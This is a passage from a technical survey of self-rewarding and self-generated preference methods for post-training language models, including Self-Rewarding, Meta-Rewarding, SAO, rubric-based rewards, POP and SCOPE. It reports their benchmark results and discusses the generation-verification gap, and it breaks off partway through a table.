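Developers had already run several rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy itself as the reward model. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 70B base model on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging answers, each with a short justification and a score. A model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

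The grading prompt awards up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organized, and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6 percent with a prompt that described each of the five grades as a separate category.

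For each new prompt, the policy wrote four answers at a temperature of 0.7 and scored each of them three times. Suppose the prompt asks how to tell a neighbor that their dog barks all night:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly script, with a suggestion to offer help | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| A friendly script | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| General advice to communicate openly | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
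| A summary of noise regulations | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The middle two are discarded. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 percent after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4 percent after one round of DPO and 20.4 percent after two, while the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The win rates aren't corrected for length, so some of the gain may come from the evaluator's preference for long answers. In a blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers to those of a model fine-tuned only on the human-written examples. The margin grew with each round.

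Two other experiments show which parts of the method mattered. Without the judging examples, the model gave almost everything a 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs. Yuan and colleagues also tried SFT on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5, with no rejected answers. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons with the fine-tuned baseline and lost 30 percent. The model therefore seems to have learned from the contrast between good and bad answers, and little from imitating its best ones.

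In the "self-rewarding" recipe, the policy labels its own answers, but other models handle some of the other steps. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, wrote the prompts. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared successive versions of the policy on validation prompts, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop training.

### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

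Yuan and colleagues' DPO pairs contained only answers, so the model got no direct training in judging after the initial fine-tuning. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training by giving the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgments.

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, it answered 5,000 prompts seven times each, at a temperature of 0.8, and wrote 11 judgments of every answer. Each answer's rank came from the average of its 11 scores. For each prompt, a program then selected the answer whose scores varied most, because the model's judging was least certain there. The model compared the judgments of this answer two at a time, in both orders, and chose the more accurate one. A chess-style rating system turned these choices into a ranking, and the top and bottom judgments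 formed a DPO pair. The model trained on these pairs together with DPO pairs of answers.

To stop answers from growing longer, the program was changed to use length as well as score when selecting answer pairs. Suppose the highest average score for a prompt is 4.6 and the lowest is 3.6. With the control parameter at 0.4, the program treats answers scoring 4.2 or higher as equally good and picks the shortest as the preferred answer. It treats answers scoring 4.0 or lower as equally bad and picks the longest as the rejected answer.

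| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| After SFT on judging examples | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| After four rounds of Self-Rewarding with length control | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| After four rounds of Meta-Rewarding | 39.4 | 29.1 |

Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters, so these gains are more convincing than the earlier raw win rates. But Self-Rewarding with length control, which doesn't use the meta-judge, accounts for 10 of the 14 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT. The meta-judge's advantage on Arena-Hard is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds because the meta-judge had developed its own biases.

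The policy scored 27.9 on AlpacaEval 2 when it chose its own answer pairs for the first round, but 24.6 when Starling-RM-34B, a larger, separate reward model, chose them. The paper suggests that Starling's bias toward long answers may be the cause.

### Self-Alignment Optimization: prompts from personas

Both of these methods took their prompts from another model. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), in which the model writes its own prompts. A program gives the model a persona from Persona Hub, a large collection of character descriptions built automatically from web text, and the model writes one question that this person might ask. It then answers the question twice at a temperature of 0.6, compares the two answers directly, and chooses the better one.

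By default SAO trains with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss for one pair is:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x) \;-\; \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. The margin γ sets how far the preferred answer should lead. Yin and colleagues chose SimPO because the synthetic answers were long, mostly 400 to 800 words.

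They trained two instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 60,000 examples each:

| Benchmark | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1 | 69.2 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 38.1 | 66.0 | 22.6 | 39.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 54.3 | 20.6 | 28.1 |

The raw win rates rose more than the length-controlled ones, which suggests that the answers became longer. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Gemma's length-controlled win rate rose by 18 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by between 4 and 11 points with three open models that Yin and colleagues used as additional judges.

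Much smaller datasets seem to be enough. Gemma's raw win rate, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator, rose from 39 to 74 percent with 10,000 examples and was no higher with 60,000. Further experiments with 10,000 examples changed one part of the method at a time. SimPO reached a win rate of 74 percent and DPO reached 50 percent on the same data, a larger difference than many of those between labeling methods. Without personas, 46 percent of the prompts were repeats and the win rate was 62.5 percent, compared with 72.3 percent with personas. Prompts sampled from UltraFeedback, an existing collection used in many preference-training experiments, led to a win rate of 55.8 percent.

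Yin and colleagues then had one model write the answers and another judge them. When Gemma judged pairs written by Llama, the trained Gemma model reached a raw win rate of 73 percent, almost as high as with its own answers. When Llama judged pairs written by Gemma, the win rate was 34 percent, lower than before training. At least for these two models, the choice of judge therefore mattered much more than which model wrote the answers.

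Training on Gemma's own feedback also led to a higher raw win rate than training on feedback from any other source, with 74.0 percent against 68.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini's feedback. With length control, GPT-4o-mini's feedback led to 71.5 percent and Gemma's own to 70.3 percent, so the paper's claim that Gemma's own feedback was best holds only for raw win rates. Gemma may have seemed a better judge partly because it preferred longer answers. GPT-4o's feedback led to lower scores on both measures, so a stronger model's preferences did not automatically make better training data.

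SAO comes closer than the earlier methods to using only self-generated data, since the policy generates the prompts, answers and labels. The personas still come from outside, and both models had already been post-trained by their developers.

### Judging with a good answer in view

A mathematics checker can compare an answer with the correct one. Shi and colleagues tried to do something similar for open-ended tasks by giving an LLM judge a reference, a good answer written by a stronger model, to use when comparing two other answers. They prompt the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how the reference meets the request, and discourage material that goes beyond it.

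In a first test, 11 open models judged five sets of comparisons labeled by people, with and without reference answers from GPT-4o. Average agreement with the human labels was 73.7 percent without a reference and 79.1 percent with one. An older prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0 percent. Weaker judges generally gained more, probably because they were less able to spot errors unaided.

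For training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each of UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts, for about $40 in total. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first learned to imitate these references through SFT. It then wrote five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and compared every pair, using the reference as a guide. The answers with the best and worst records became the DPO pair.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
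|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| After SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| After DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| After DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

Showing the judge a reference raised Llama's scores by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. A version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.9 and 2.3 points. Llama's final scores were about the same as when ArmoRM, a specially trained reward model, chose the pairs (73.9 and 58.6).

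The references bring in outside supervision at two stages. The model gains 29 of its 48 points on AlpacaEval 2 from imitating DeepSeek-V3, before it judges any answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers then guide the preference labels during DPO. Shi and colleagues write that the method needs no external human or AI feedback, which is true only if "feedback" means preference labels. Elsewhere they call it "semi-self-improvement", which is more accurate.

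The benefit also varied with the source of the references. Showing the judge references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. In another test, a program replaced the model judge and ranked answers by the words and two-word phrases they shared with DeepSeek-V3's references. Llama then scored 52.1 on Arena-Hard, close to the 53.8 it reached by judging its own answers without references. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 56.4 with the program, far below the 67.5 from self-judging.

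The same model has different starting scores in this table and the Meta-Rewarding table. On Arena-Hard, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at 27.1 here and at 20.6 there. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and changing the judge can shift every score. Gains within one experiment are therefore more informative than differences between papers.

*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) avoids ranking altogether. The policy writes an answer, then revises it using a high-quality answer as a reference. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the revision is better than the original. To make that more likely, *SGPO* first trains the policy on revisions written by GPT-4 Turbo, which is another source of outside supervision.

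### Scores, comparisons and probabilities

An absolute score needs only one judgment per answer, but it works poorly when the answers are similar. On a five-point scale, most of a capable model's answers get a 4 or a 5. *Meta-Rewarding* averaged 11 judgments to separate them, but the scores still moved toward 5 during training and became less informative. *ALMA* (2024) reports that asking a base model for whole numbers from 0 to 10 gave suboptimal results, and instead trains the judge to produce finer, real-valued scores. A rubric written for each prompt can also make an absolute score more precise.

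In pairwise comparison, the judge only has to pick the better of two answers, without scoring either. The number of comparisons rises quickly, from one for two answers to ten for five and 45 for ten. Shi and colleagues needed 600,000 comparisons for 60,000 prompts. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, and a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with such cycles by rewarding each answer according to how many of its comparisons it wins. The policy writes four answers, which make six pairs, and judges each pair four times, with the order reversed in half of the judgments. Only pairs of similar length count, and a win by the shorter answer counts for more. Each judgment also receives a reward, +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the answers and −1 if it contradicts it. An algorithm adapted from GRPO trains the policy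 on both rewards.

SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4 to 59.9 percent, while Self-Rewarding reached 51.3 percent and Meta-Rewarding 54.7 percent in the same experiments. These results don't isolate the effect of comparing answers instead of scoring them, because SERL also learns from new answers throughout training, and Ou and colleagues removed the initial SFT from the other two methods to keep out external data. Yuan and colleagues had found that initial training on judging was important. A version of SERL without the reward for judgments scored only 54.5 percent, so much of its gain came from training the judge. However, that reward measures consistency, so a judge that always preferred flowery prose would receive the full reward.

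A third option is to read the preference from the model's probabilities. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ask the model whether an answer is suitable, to be answered with "Yes" or "No", and look at how likely each word is as the first token of the reply. The score is:

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

In one example, a correct Python function for Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67 and a faulty one scores 0.35. A model that would say "Yes" to two answers can still give "Yes" a different probability for each, so ties are rare. The model needs to read each answer only once.

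On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, these probabilities identified the better answer far more often than self-assigned scores from 1 to 5 did. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probabilities were right for 77.7 percent of pairs and the scores for 49.8 percent. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 78.1 and 17.4 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent. The scores probably did so poorly because they often tied and a tie counted as an error. A tie yields no training pair, but it doesn't mean the model preferred the worse answer.

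Garg and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with four answers to each. On a sample of AlpacaEval prompts, its win rate rose from 68.0 percent to 78.2 percent with labels from probabilities, 77.4 percent with labels from a separate reward model, and 69.6 percent with labels from scores. These results come from single runs. The method also depends on a suitable question for each kind of prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the question for the wrong category lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 77.7 to 58.4 percent. Garg and colleagues left out pairwise comparison because it is sensitive to the order of the answers, so their results can't show which of the three approaches is best.

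A model's probabilities can be used to rank its answers without asking it to grade them. DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so a model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proposes using this implicit reward for further training. The preferred answer is the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model's. The new labels therefore carry over whatever preferences the first round of DPO taught, including any that came from people or a stronger model.

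### Where the data come from

In every method below, the policy generates the answers used in its DPO or reinforcement-learning stage. Most of the outside help comes through the prompts, the references or the judge's earlier training.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2-Chat 70B, from human and model-written examples | Policy | Policy's scores, after SFT on judgments that match human rankings |
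| Meta-Rewarding | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Policy | Policy's scores, after the same SFT and training on its own judgments |
| SAO | Policy, with personas from Persona Hub | Policy | Policy's comparisons |
| Reference-guided judging | UltraFeedback | Policy, after SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | Policy's comparisons, with DeepSeek-V3's answers in view |
| SGPO | An SFT dataset | Policy, with its own revisions | Revision assumed better, after training on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions |
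| SERL | Existing datasets, including UltraFeedback | Policy | Policy's comparisons |
| IPO | UltraFeedback | Policy | Policy's probability of "Yes" |

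## How does self-play with rubrics work, from document to trained model?

In self-play with rubrics, one model writes the questions, the answers and the rubrics, and the rubric scores become the training signal. A rubric divides grading into separate checks, which are easier to inspect than a model's overall judgment of which of its two answers is better. The main difficulty is that a model that lacks a fact when it answers will usually lack it when it grades too. Two methods from 2026, POP and SCOPE, address this by having the model write each rubric from a document it doesn't see when it answers.

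### How a rubric becomes a reward

One question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with a dangerous excess of acid in his blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the excess too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one, and one pitfall to avoid.

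An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the total here is 5.3. An answer that meets both essential criteria, one important one and nothing else gets 2.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.51. If the rubric had a single criterion that a program could check, this would be ordinary RLVR. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. The exact weights may not matter much, since in one test removing the category labels raised the trained model's score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

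One experiment compared sources of rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. The test set was another 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
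| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8 |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the model could see a reference answer. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics helped less than providing references. Without references, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9 percent, and rubrics from GPT-4o led to 34.2 percent. Giving OpenAI's o3-mini the reference answers raised the score from 32.4 to 35.9 percent. This is encouraging for a model that has to write its own rubrics, because giving a small model more information is easier than making it as capable as GPT-4o.

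Rubrics can also draw on information other than a reference answer. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for research questions after reading web search results. They call such material "privileged information" because the model being trained doesn't have it when it answers. Training with these rubrics led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from memory and 54.8 for one general rubric applied to every question. The model had scored 54.7 before this training, so the gain with the general rubric was only 0.1 points. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation: automatically written rubrics tend to emphasize clarity, coherence and relevance over the knowledge that a particular task requires.

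### POP, step by step

POP needs neither a stronger model nor a set of reference answers. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B in the main experiments, plays every role, and the outside information comes from ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training. The researchers used a collection that included many medical papers for health questions, book descriptions for creative writing, and general web pages for instruction following. The procedure has seven steps:

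1. A program draws a document at random.
2. The model reads it and writes a question and a short reference answer. The question has to make sense on its own, without mentioning the document or giving away the answer.
3. The model answers the question 32 times at a temperature of 1.0, without the document.
4. The model writes a rubric of one to five criteria. This time it sees the document, the reference answer and ten of the 32 answers, chosen to cover a range of lengths. The prompt tells it to sort the answers by quality and look for what separates the good ones from the bad ones. Each criterion has a weight and, where possible, a correct answer taken from the document.
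5. The model grades every answer on every criterion, with 0 for bad, 1 for medium and 2 for good.
6. A program removes malformed output and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
7. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

An answer's score is the weighted average of its grades:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion and g is its grade. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the grades are 2, 1 and 0, the score is (6 + 2 + 0) ÷ 6, or 1.33 out of 2.

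In one example from the health data, the document is a paper on a family of bacterial enzymes. The model wrote a question about which enzymes could break down a certain modified building block of RNA, and how to test them. The rubric gives a weight of 4 to naming the right enzymes, 3 to the design of the experiment, and 3 to its clinical relevance. The preferred answer got a 1 on each criterion and scored 1.0. The rejected answer got a 1 only for the design of the experiment and scored 0.3.

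The preferred answer didn't name any of the four enzymes on the rubric's list. Under the grading instructions, it should have received a 0 for that criterion, which would have lowered its score to 0.6. It would still have won, so the error did not change the training pair. But the preferred answer in a correctly ordered pair can still be wrong on the main point, and DPO raises its probability relative to the other answer's.

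To counter judges' bias toward long answers, the program keeps a pair only if the two answers differ in length by at most 100 words. If the top answer to a question has 420 words and the bottom one 260, the program drops the question instead of looking for a closer match. This loses some pairs in which the longer answer was better, and it reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. If the preferred answer were 80 words longer in every pair, DPO would still learn to favor length.

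### Why the document gives the grader an advantage

Without the document, a model's gaps in knowledge affect both its answers and its grading. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will write that and then mark the statement as correct. Given the right medical article, it only has to compare the statement with the text. In POP the grader doesn't read the document, but the rubric in its prompt includes the relevant facts. This widens the generation-verification gap without requiring a more capable grader.

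POP tested this by removing the document at different stages and training on the resulting health data. When the model wrote its rubrics without the document, the trained model's score on 500 HealthBench questions fell to 29 percent. The score fell further when the model also wrote the questions without documents. But the document had only a modest effect on the preference labels, raising their agreement with a stronger model's rankings from 82 to 85 percent.

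The rubric format seems to matter less than the document. When the grader saw the document but gave a single score from 0 to 10 with no rubric, performance dropped only slightly. Using the rubric for pairwise comparisons didn't help. In that version, the model compared each answer in both orders with one of medium length, instead of comparing every possible pair.

The advantage is less clear in creative writing, where a document can supply a setting but can't establish which story is better, so judging still depends mostly on the model's own preferences. In one example, the model used a description of a biography of Theodore Roosevelt Jr. to write a prompt for a 1,000-word scene in which he requests a combat command. The rubric's criteria, such as strong leadership and respectful dialogue, could apply to almost any scene between two officers. The preferred story also got full marks for length,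 although it has only about 700 words.

### What POP improved

The researchers trained both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. They made 4,096 questions each for health and instruction following, and 8,192 for creative writing. Every run fit on one A100 GPU. Both models' scores rose in all three areas. For example, each model's win rate against GPT-4 went up by 4 percent.

The gains in creative writing were uneven. The test grades each story separately on many strengths and faults, and most of these scores improved. Neither model improved on the faults "amateurish" and "unsurprising or uncreative". The instruction-tuned model also failed to improve on seven others, including weak dialogue, purple prose and meandering. This fits with rubrics that reward stories more for including the requested elements than for being well told.

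Two comparison methods used the same material without preferences. Continued pre-training on the documents tested whether the model merely learned facts from them. SFT on the reference answers tested whether imitation would have been enough. Both caused significant losses at the learning rate the researchers first tried, so they searched for better settings. Even then, continued pre-training made the instruction-tuned model significantly worse at creative writing.

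Further tests on the health data support using DPO with extreme pairs. SFT on the highest-scoring answers did worse, as it had in the Self-Rewarding experiments. DPO on random pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other also did worse, probably because the grader is less reliable when two answers are close in quality.

The researchers also replaced Qwen with a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, at one stage at a time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, or wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, the HealthBench score was about the same as when Qwen did everything. A stronger grader therefore added little, at least for this model and this amount of data, but the researchers expect it to matter more with GRPO, which uses all the scores and not just the highest and lowest. Training with DPO on GPT-4o-mini's answers made the result worse, which the researchers attribute to DPO's sensitivity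 to text that the policy would not have written itself. SFT on GPT-4o-mini's best answers did slightly better than POP.

POP cannot teach a model to find missing facts. A model that has never read about the four bacterial enzymes can only guess, and the training pairs then reward better guesses. The questions also stay the same as the model improves. SCOPE addresses both problems.

### SCOPE: a task-setter that learns

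Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, start with three copies of one instruction-tuned model:

- The Challenger writes tasks, and training makes it better at choosing their difficulty.
- The Solver answers the tasks, and training makes its answers better.
- The Judge writes the rubrics and grades the answers. It stays frozen.

The Challenger starts from a Wikipedia article, searches one to three times for related material, and writes a task that needs all of it. The task may be a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a formal piece of writing such as an essay. The Judge checks that the task is related to the source article and that a reader could tell which people or places it refers to. It then writes three to five criteria from the material. The Solver receives only the task, but it can also search Wikipedia for missing facts, and training rewards it for doing so.

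Eight attempts by the Solver determine the Challenger's reward. The Judge marks each criterion as met or not met, with all criteria counting equally, and the program averages the results over the eight answers. If that average is ḡ, the reward for difficulty is:

$$f(\bar g) = 1 - \frac{|\bar g - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

The reward is 1 when the Solver earns half of the available credit on average. It drops to 0.6 when the average is 0.3 or 0.7, to 0.2 when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and to zero when the Solver always fails or always succeeds. A task that fails the Judge's checks gets no reward for difficulty.

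The target is one half because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same task. For scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of μ, the variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.9. A mean of one half allows wide variation but doesn't guarantee it. If a rubric has four criteria and all eight answers meet the same two, every answer scores 0.5, and the Challenger gets its full reward for a task from which the Solver can learn nothing. Autodata's legal experiment avoided this by having a judge look at the whole pattern of scores.

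After 20 training steps, the Challenger writes a new set of tasks. The Solver tries each task four times, and the program keeps the task if the average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. The Solver then trains on 5,120 of the kept tasks for 20 steps with GRPO. In the next round, the Challenger writes tasks for the improved Solver. The main experiments have three rounds.

The Solver's reward is mostly its rubric score, with smaller amounts for using the right format and for searching up to three times. A length penalty leaves the rubric score unchanged for answers up to 1,024 tokens, then reduces it smoothly to 5 percent of its original value at 2,048 tokens. For example, a 1,536-token answer that the Judge scored 0.8 would count for 0.42. In tests with Qwen3-8B, removing either this penalty or the checks on the Challenger's tasks left the model below its starting score after three rounds.

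The Challenger's tasks became harder during training. In the first round, it used an article about the *El Faro*, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015, to generate questions about which hurricane it was and how many people died, both of which the article stated. In the third round, it also found a document about the official investigation and generated a question about whether the sinking was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. To answer well, the Solver had to find information about the captain's route, the company's safety management and the condition of the ship. When Kwan and colleagues froze the Challenger after the first round, its tasks became too easy for the Solver, which gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the Challenger kept learning.

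### SCOPE against 9,000 curated prompts

For comparison, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO on about 9,000 prompts from *DR Tulu*, with rubrics written by stronger models. The frozen base model graded the answers in both cases. The scores below are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks covering research, planning, health, general requests and creative writing.

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE, round 1 | SCOPE, round 3 |
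|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 35.8 | 38.5 |

SCOPE scored 1.4 and 1.6 points higher on the Qwen models and 0.5 points lower on OLMo-3. The paper gives no standard errors, so the results show only that the two approaches are roughly equal. SCOPE also needs more computation, because it trains the Challenger and tests every task before using it.

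The comparison with the untrained models is more convincing. All three models improved by at least 5 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in training, graded the benchmarks. Some of the first-round gain came from learning the format for repeated searches, but scores kept rising in later rounds. Qwen3-8B reached 44.8 after six rounds, although the gain per round shrank from about 2 points to 0.4. Averaged across the three models, the improvement was largest on research and scholarly questions (11.1 points) and smallest on general and health requests (3.0 points).

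On creative writing, training on the curated prompts lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 24.9 to 21.0, while SCOPE raised it to 28.4. Kwan and colleagues suggest that practice with documents built general skills that carried over to stories. But when they removed the Challenger's formal writing tasks and kept the other three types, the creative writing score was 20.3, below the original 24.9. The gain therefore seems to have depended on practice writing essays and reports, not just on working with documents. On HealthBench, by contrast, removing any one of the four task types raised the score from 28.1 to between 28.9 and 30.9, even though it lowered the overall average.

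Kwan and colleagues also varied the size of the models used for the Judge's two jobs, writing rubrics and grading answers, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, changing one job at a time. Changing the grader's size moved the average by only 0.7 points. Compared with the standard 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter one raised it by only 0.5. A task about a proposed sports arena in Bellevue, Washington, shows why. The smallest model's rubric required "key events" and accurate financial details, which almost any answer on the topic could seem to provide. The 8-billion-parameter model's rubric required the $150 million cost and the $125,000 price of the basketball team. A small model can check for those figures when they are in the rubric, but may not include them when it writes the rubric itself.

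### Where outside help enters

Neither POP nor SCOPE uses human labels, curated prompts or a stronger model during training. But both depend on human-written documents, and POP's developers chose a suitable collection for each kind of task and wrote the instructions for turning it into questions. SCOPE's models had already been through their developers' post-training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by contrast, OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from existing reference answers and graded every response. *DR Tulu* used GPT-5 to produce 16,000 examples for initial SFT, GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to grade. Training on the GPT-5 examples raised the average score from 31.9 to 53.9. In the reinforcement-learning stage that followed, replacing both GPT-4.1 models with Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, lowered the average after 1,000 steps only from 59.6 to 58.3. Most of the outside help therefore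 came through the examples, and the paper's conclusion that its method doesn't rely on a stronger model applies only to the reinforcement-learning stage.

Kwan and colleagues also tested the finished *DR Tulu* model with their own, simpler search tool. It averaged 44.1 on the eight benchmarks, while SCOPE, trained for three rounds from the same Qwen3-8B, averaged 43.1. Despite similar averages, the two models had very different strengths. *DR Tulu* scored 70.1 on one deep-research benchmark, where SCOPE scored 57.6, but only 4.4 on creative writing, where SCOPE scored 28.4.

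Self-made rubrics can also work without documents if something else keeps them informative. *DR Tulu* added new criteria during training by comparing the model's latest answers. Some of these criteria penalized tricks such as copying search results word for word. Every 100 training steps, Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion for stories and gave it half of the total weight. Their Qwen3-4B model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. It won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original model, and human readers preferred its stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. A model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores won 57.5 percent of its comparisons with the original.

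*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer itself. The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads a small frozen judge to score a better answer above a worse one. Many of the "better" answers are ones the policy wrote later in training. This removes the need for outside labels, although the prompts come from the curated *Tulu 3* collection. It also assumes the policy is improving. If later answers are only longer or more elaborate, the rubric writer will learn to reward those traits.

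## How often are self-made preferences wrong, and what happens when the cycle repeats?

A model that ranks its own answers will sometimes prefer the worse one, and training on that pair moves it toward the worse answer. If the cycle repeats, the model trained on that error writes the next round's answers and, in many methods, labels them too. How much a model can gain from its own labels depends on the generation-verification gap, which is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers.

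### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the gap into a number. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that model f writes, for example the share that are correct. A judge g gives each answer a score û_g, and a rule w uses the scores to decide how much each answer counts. The rule might keep every answer that scores 8 or more and drop the rest. The gap is the improvement in average quality:

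$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When a model judges its own answers, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then judges its own answers, accepting three of the four right ones and two of the six wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 60 percent are right, compared with 40 percent of all its answers, so the gap is 20 points. If it accepts half of each kind, 40 percent of the accepted answers are right and the gap is zero. Training on those answers can't make the model more accurate, however many it labels. The gap is positive only if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

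Models have trouble judging their own answers to factual questions, because a model that lacks a fact when it answers usually lacks it when it judges too. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models of four sizes on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest answered 41 percent correctly, but none gained as much as one percentage point by filtering its own answers.

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku requires only the rules, but among the Qwen-2 models only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, could improve its answers to four-by-four puzzles by judging them. It solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles without filtering and about 26 percent with it, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of the judging methods that Song and colleagues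 tried.

They also had different models write and judge. The gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable writers, because a stronger writer's errors are harder to spot. If a model improves at writing but not at judging, its labels will therefore become less useful.

The definition requires knowing the true quality of each answer. Nobody knows this for open-ended tasks, so researchers usually compare the model's labels with those of a stronger model.

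### How often POP's labels agree with a stronger model's

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), which introduced POP, reports this comparison for the health data from Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini wrote new rubrics for the same questions and graded the same answers, and the researchers treated its rankings as correct. They reported Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the full rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also reported the share of training pairs in which GPT-4o-mini ranked the preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one.

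| How Qwen ranked the answers | Standard of comparison | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
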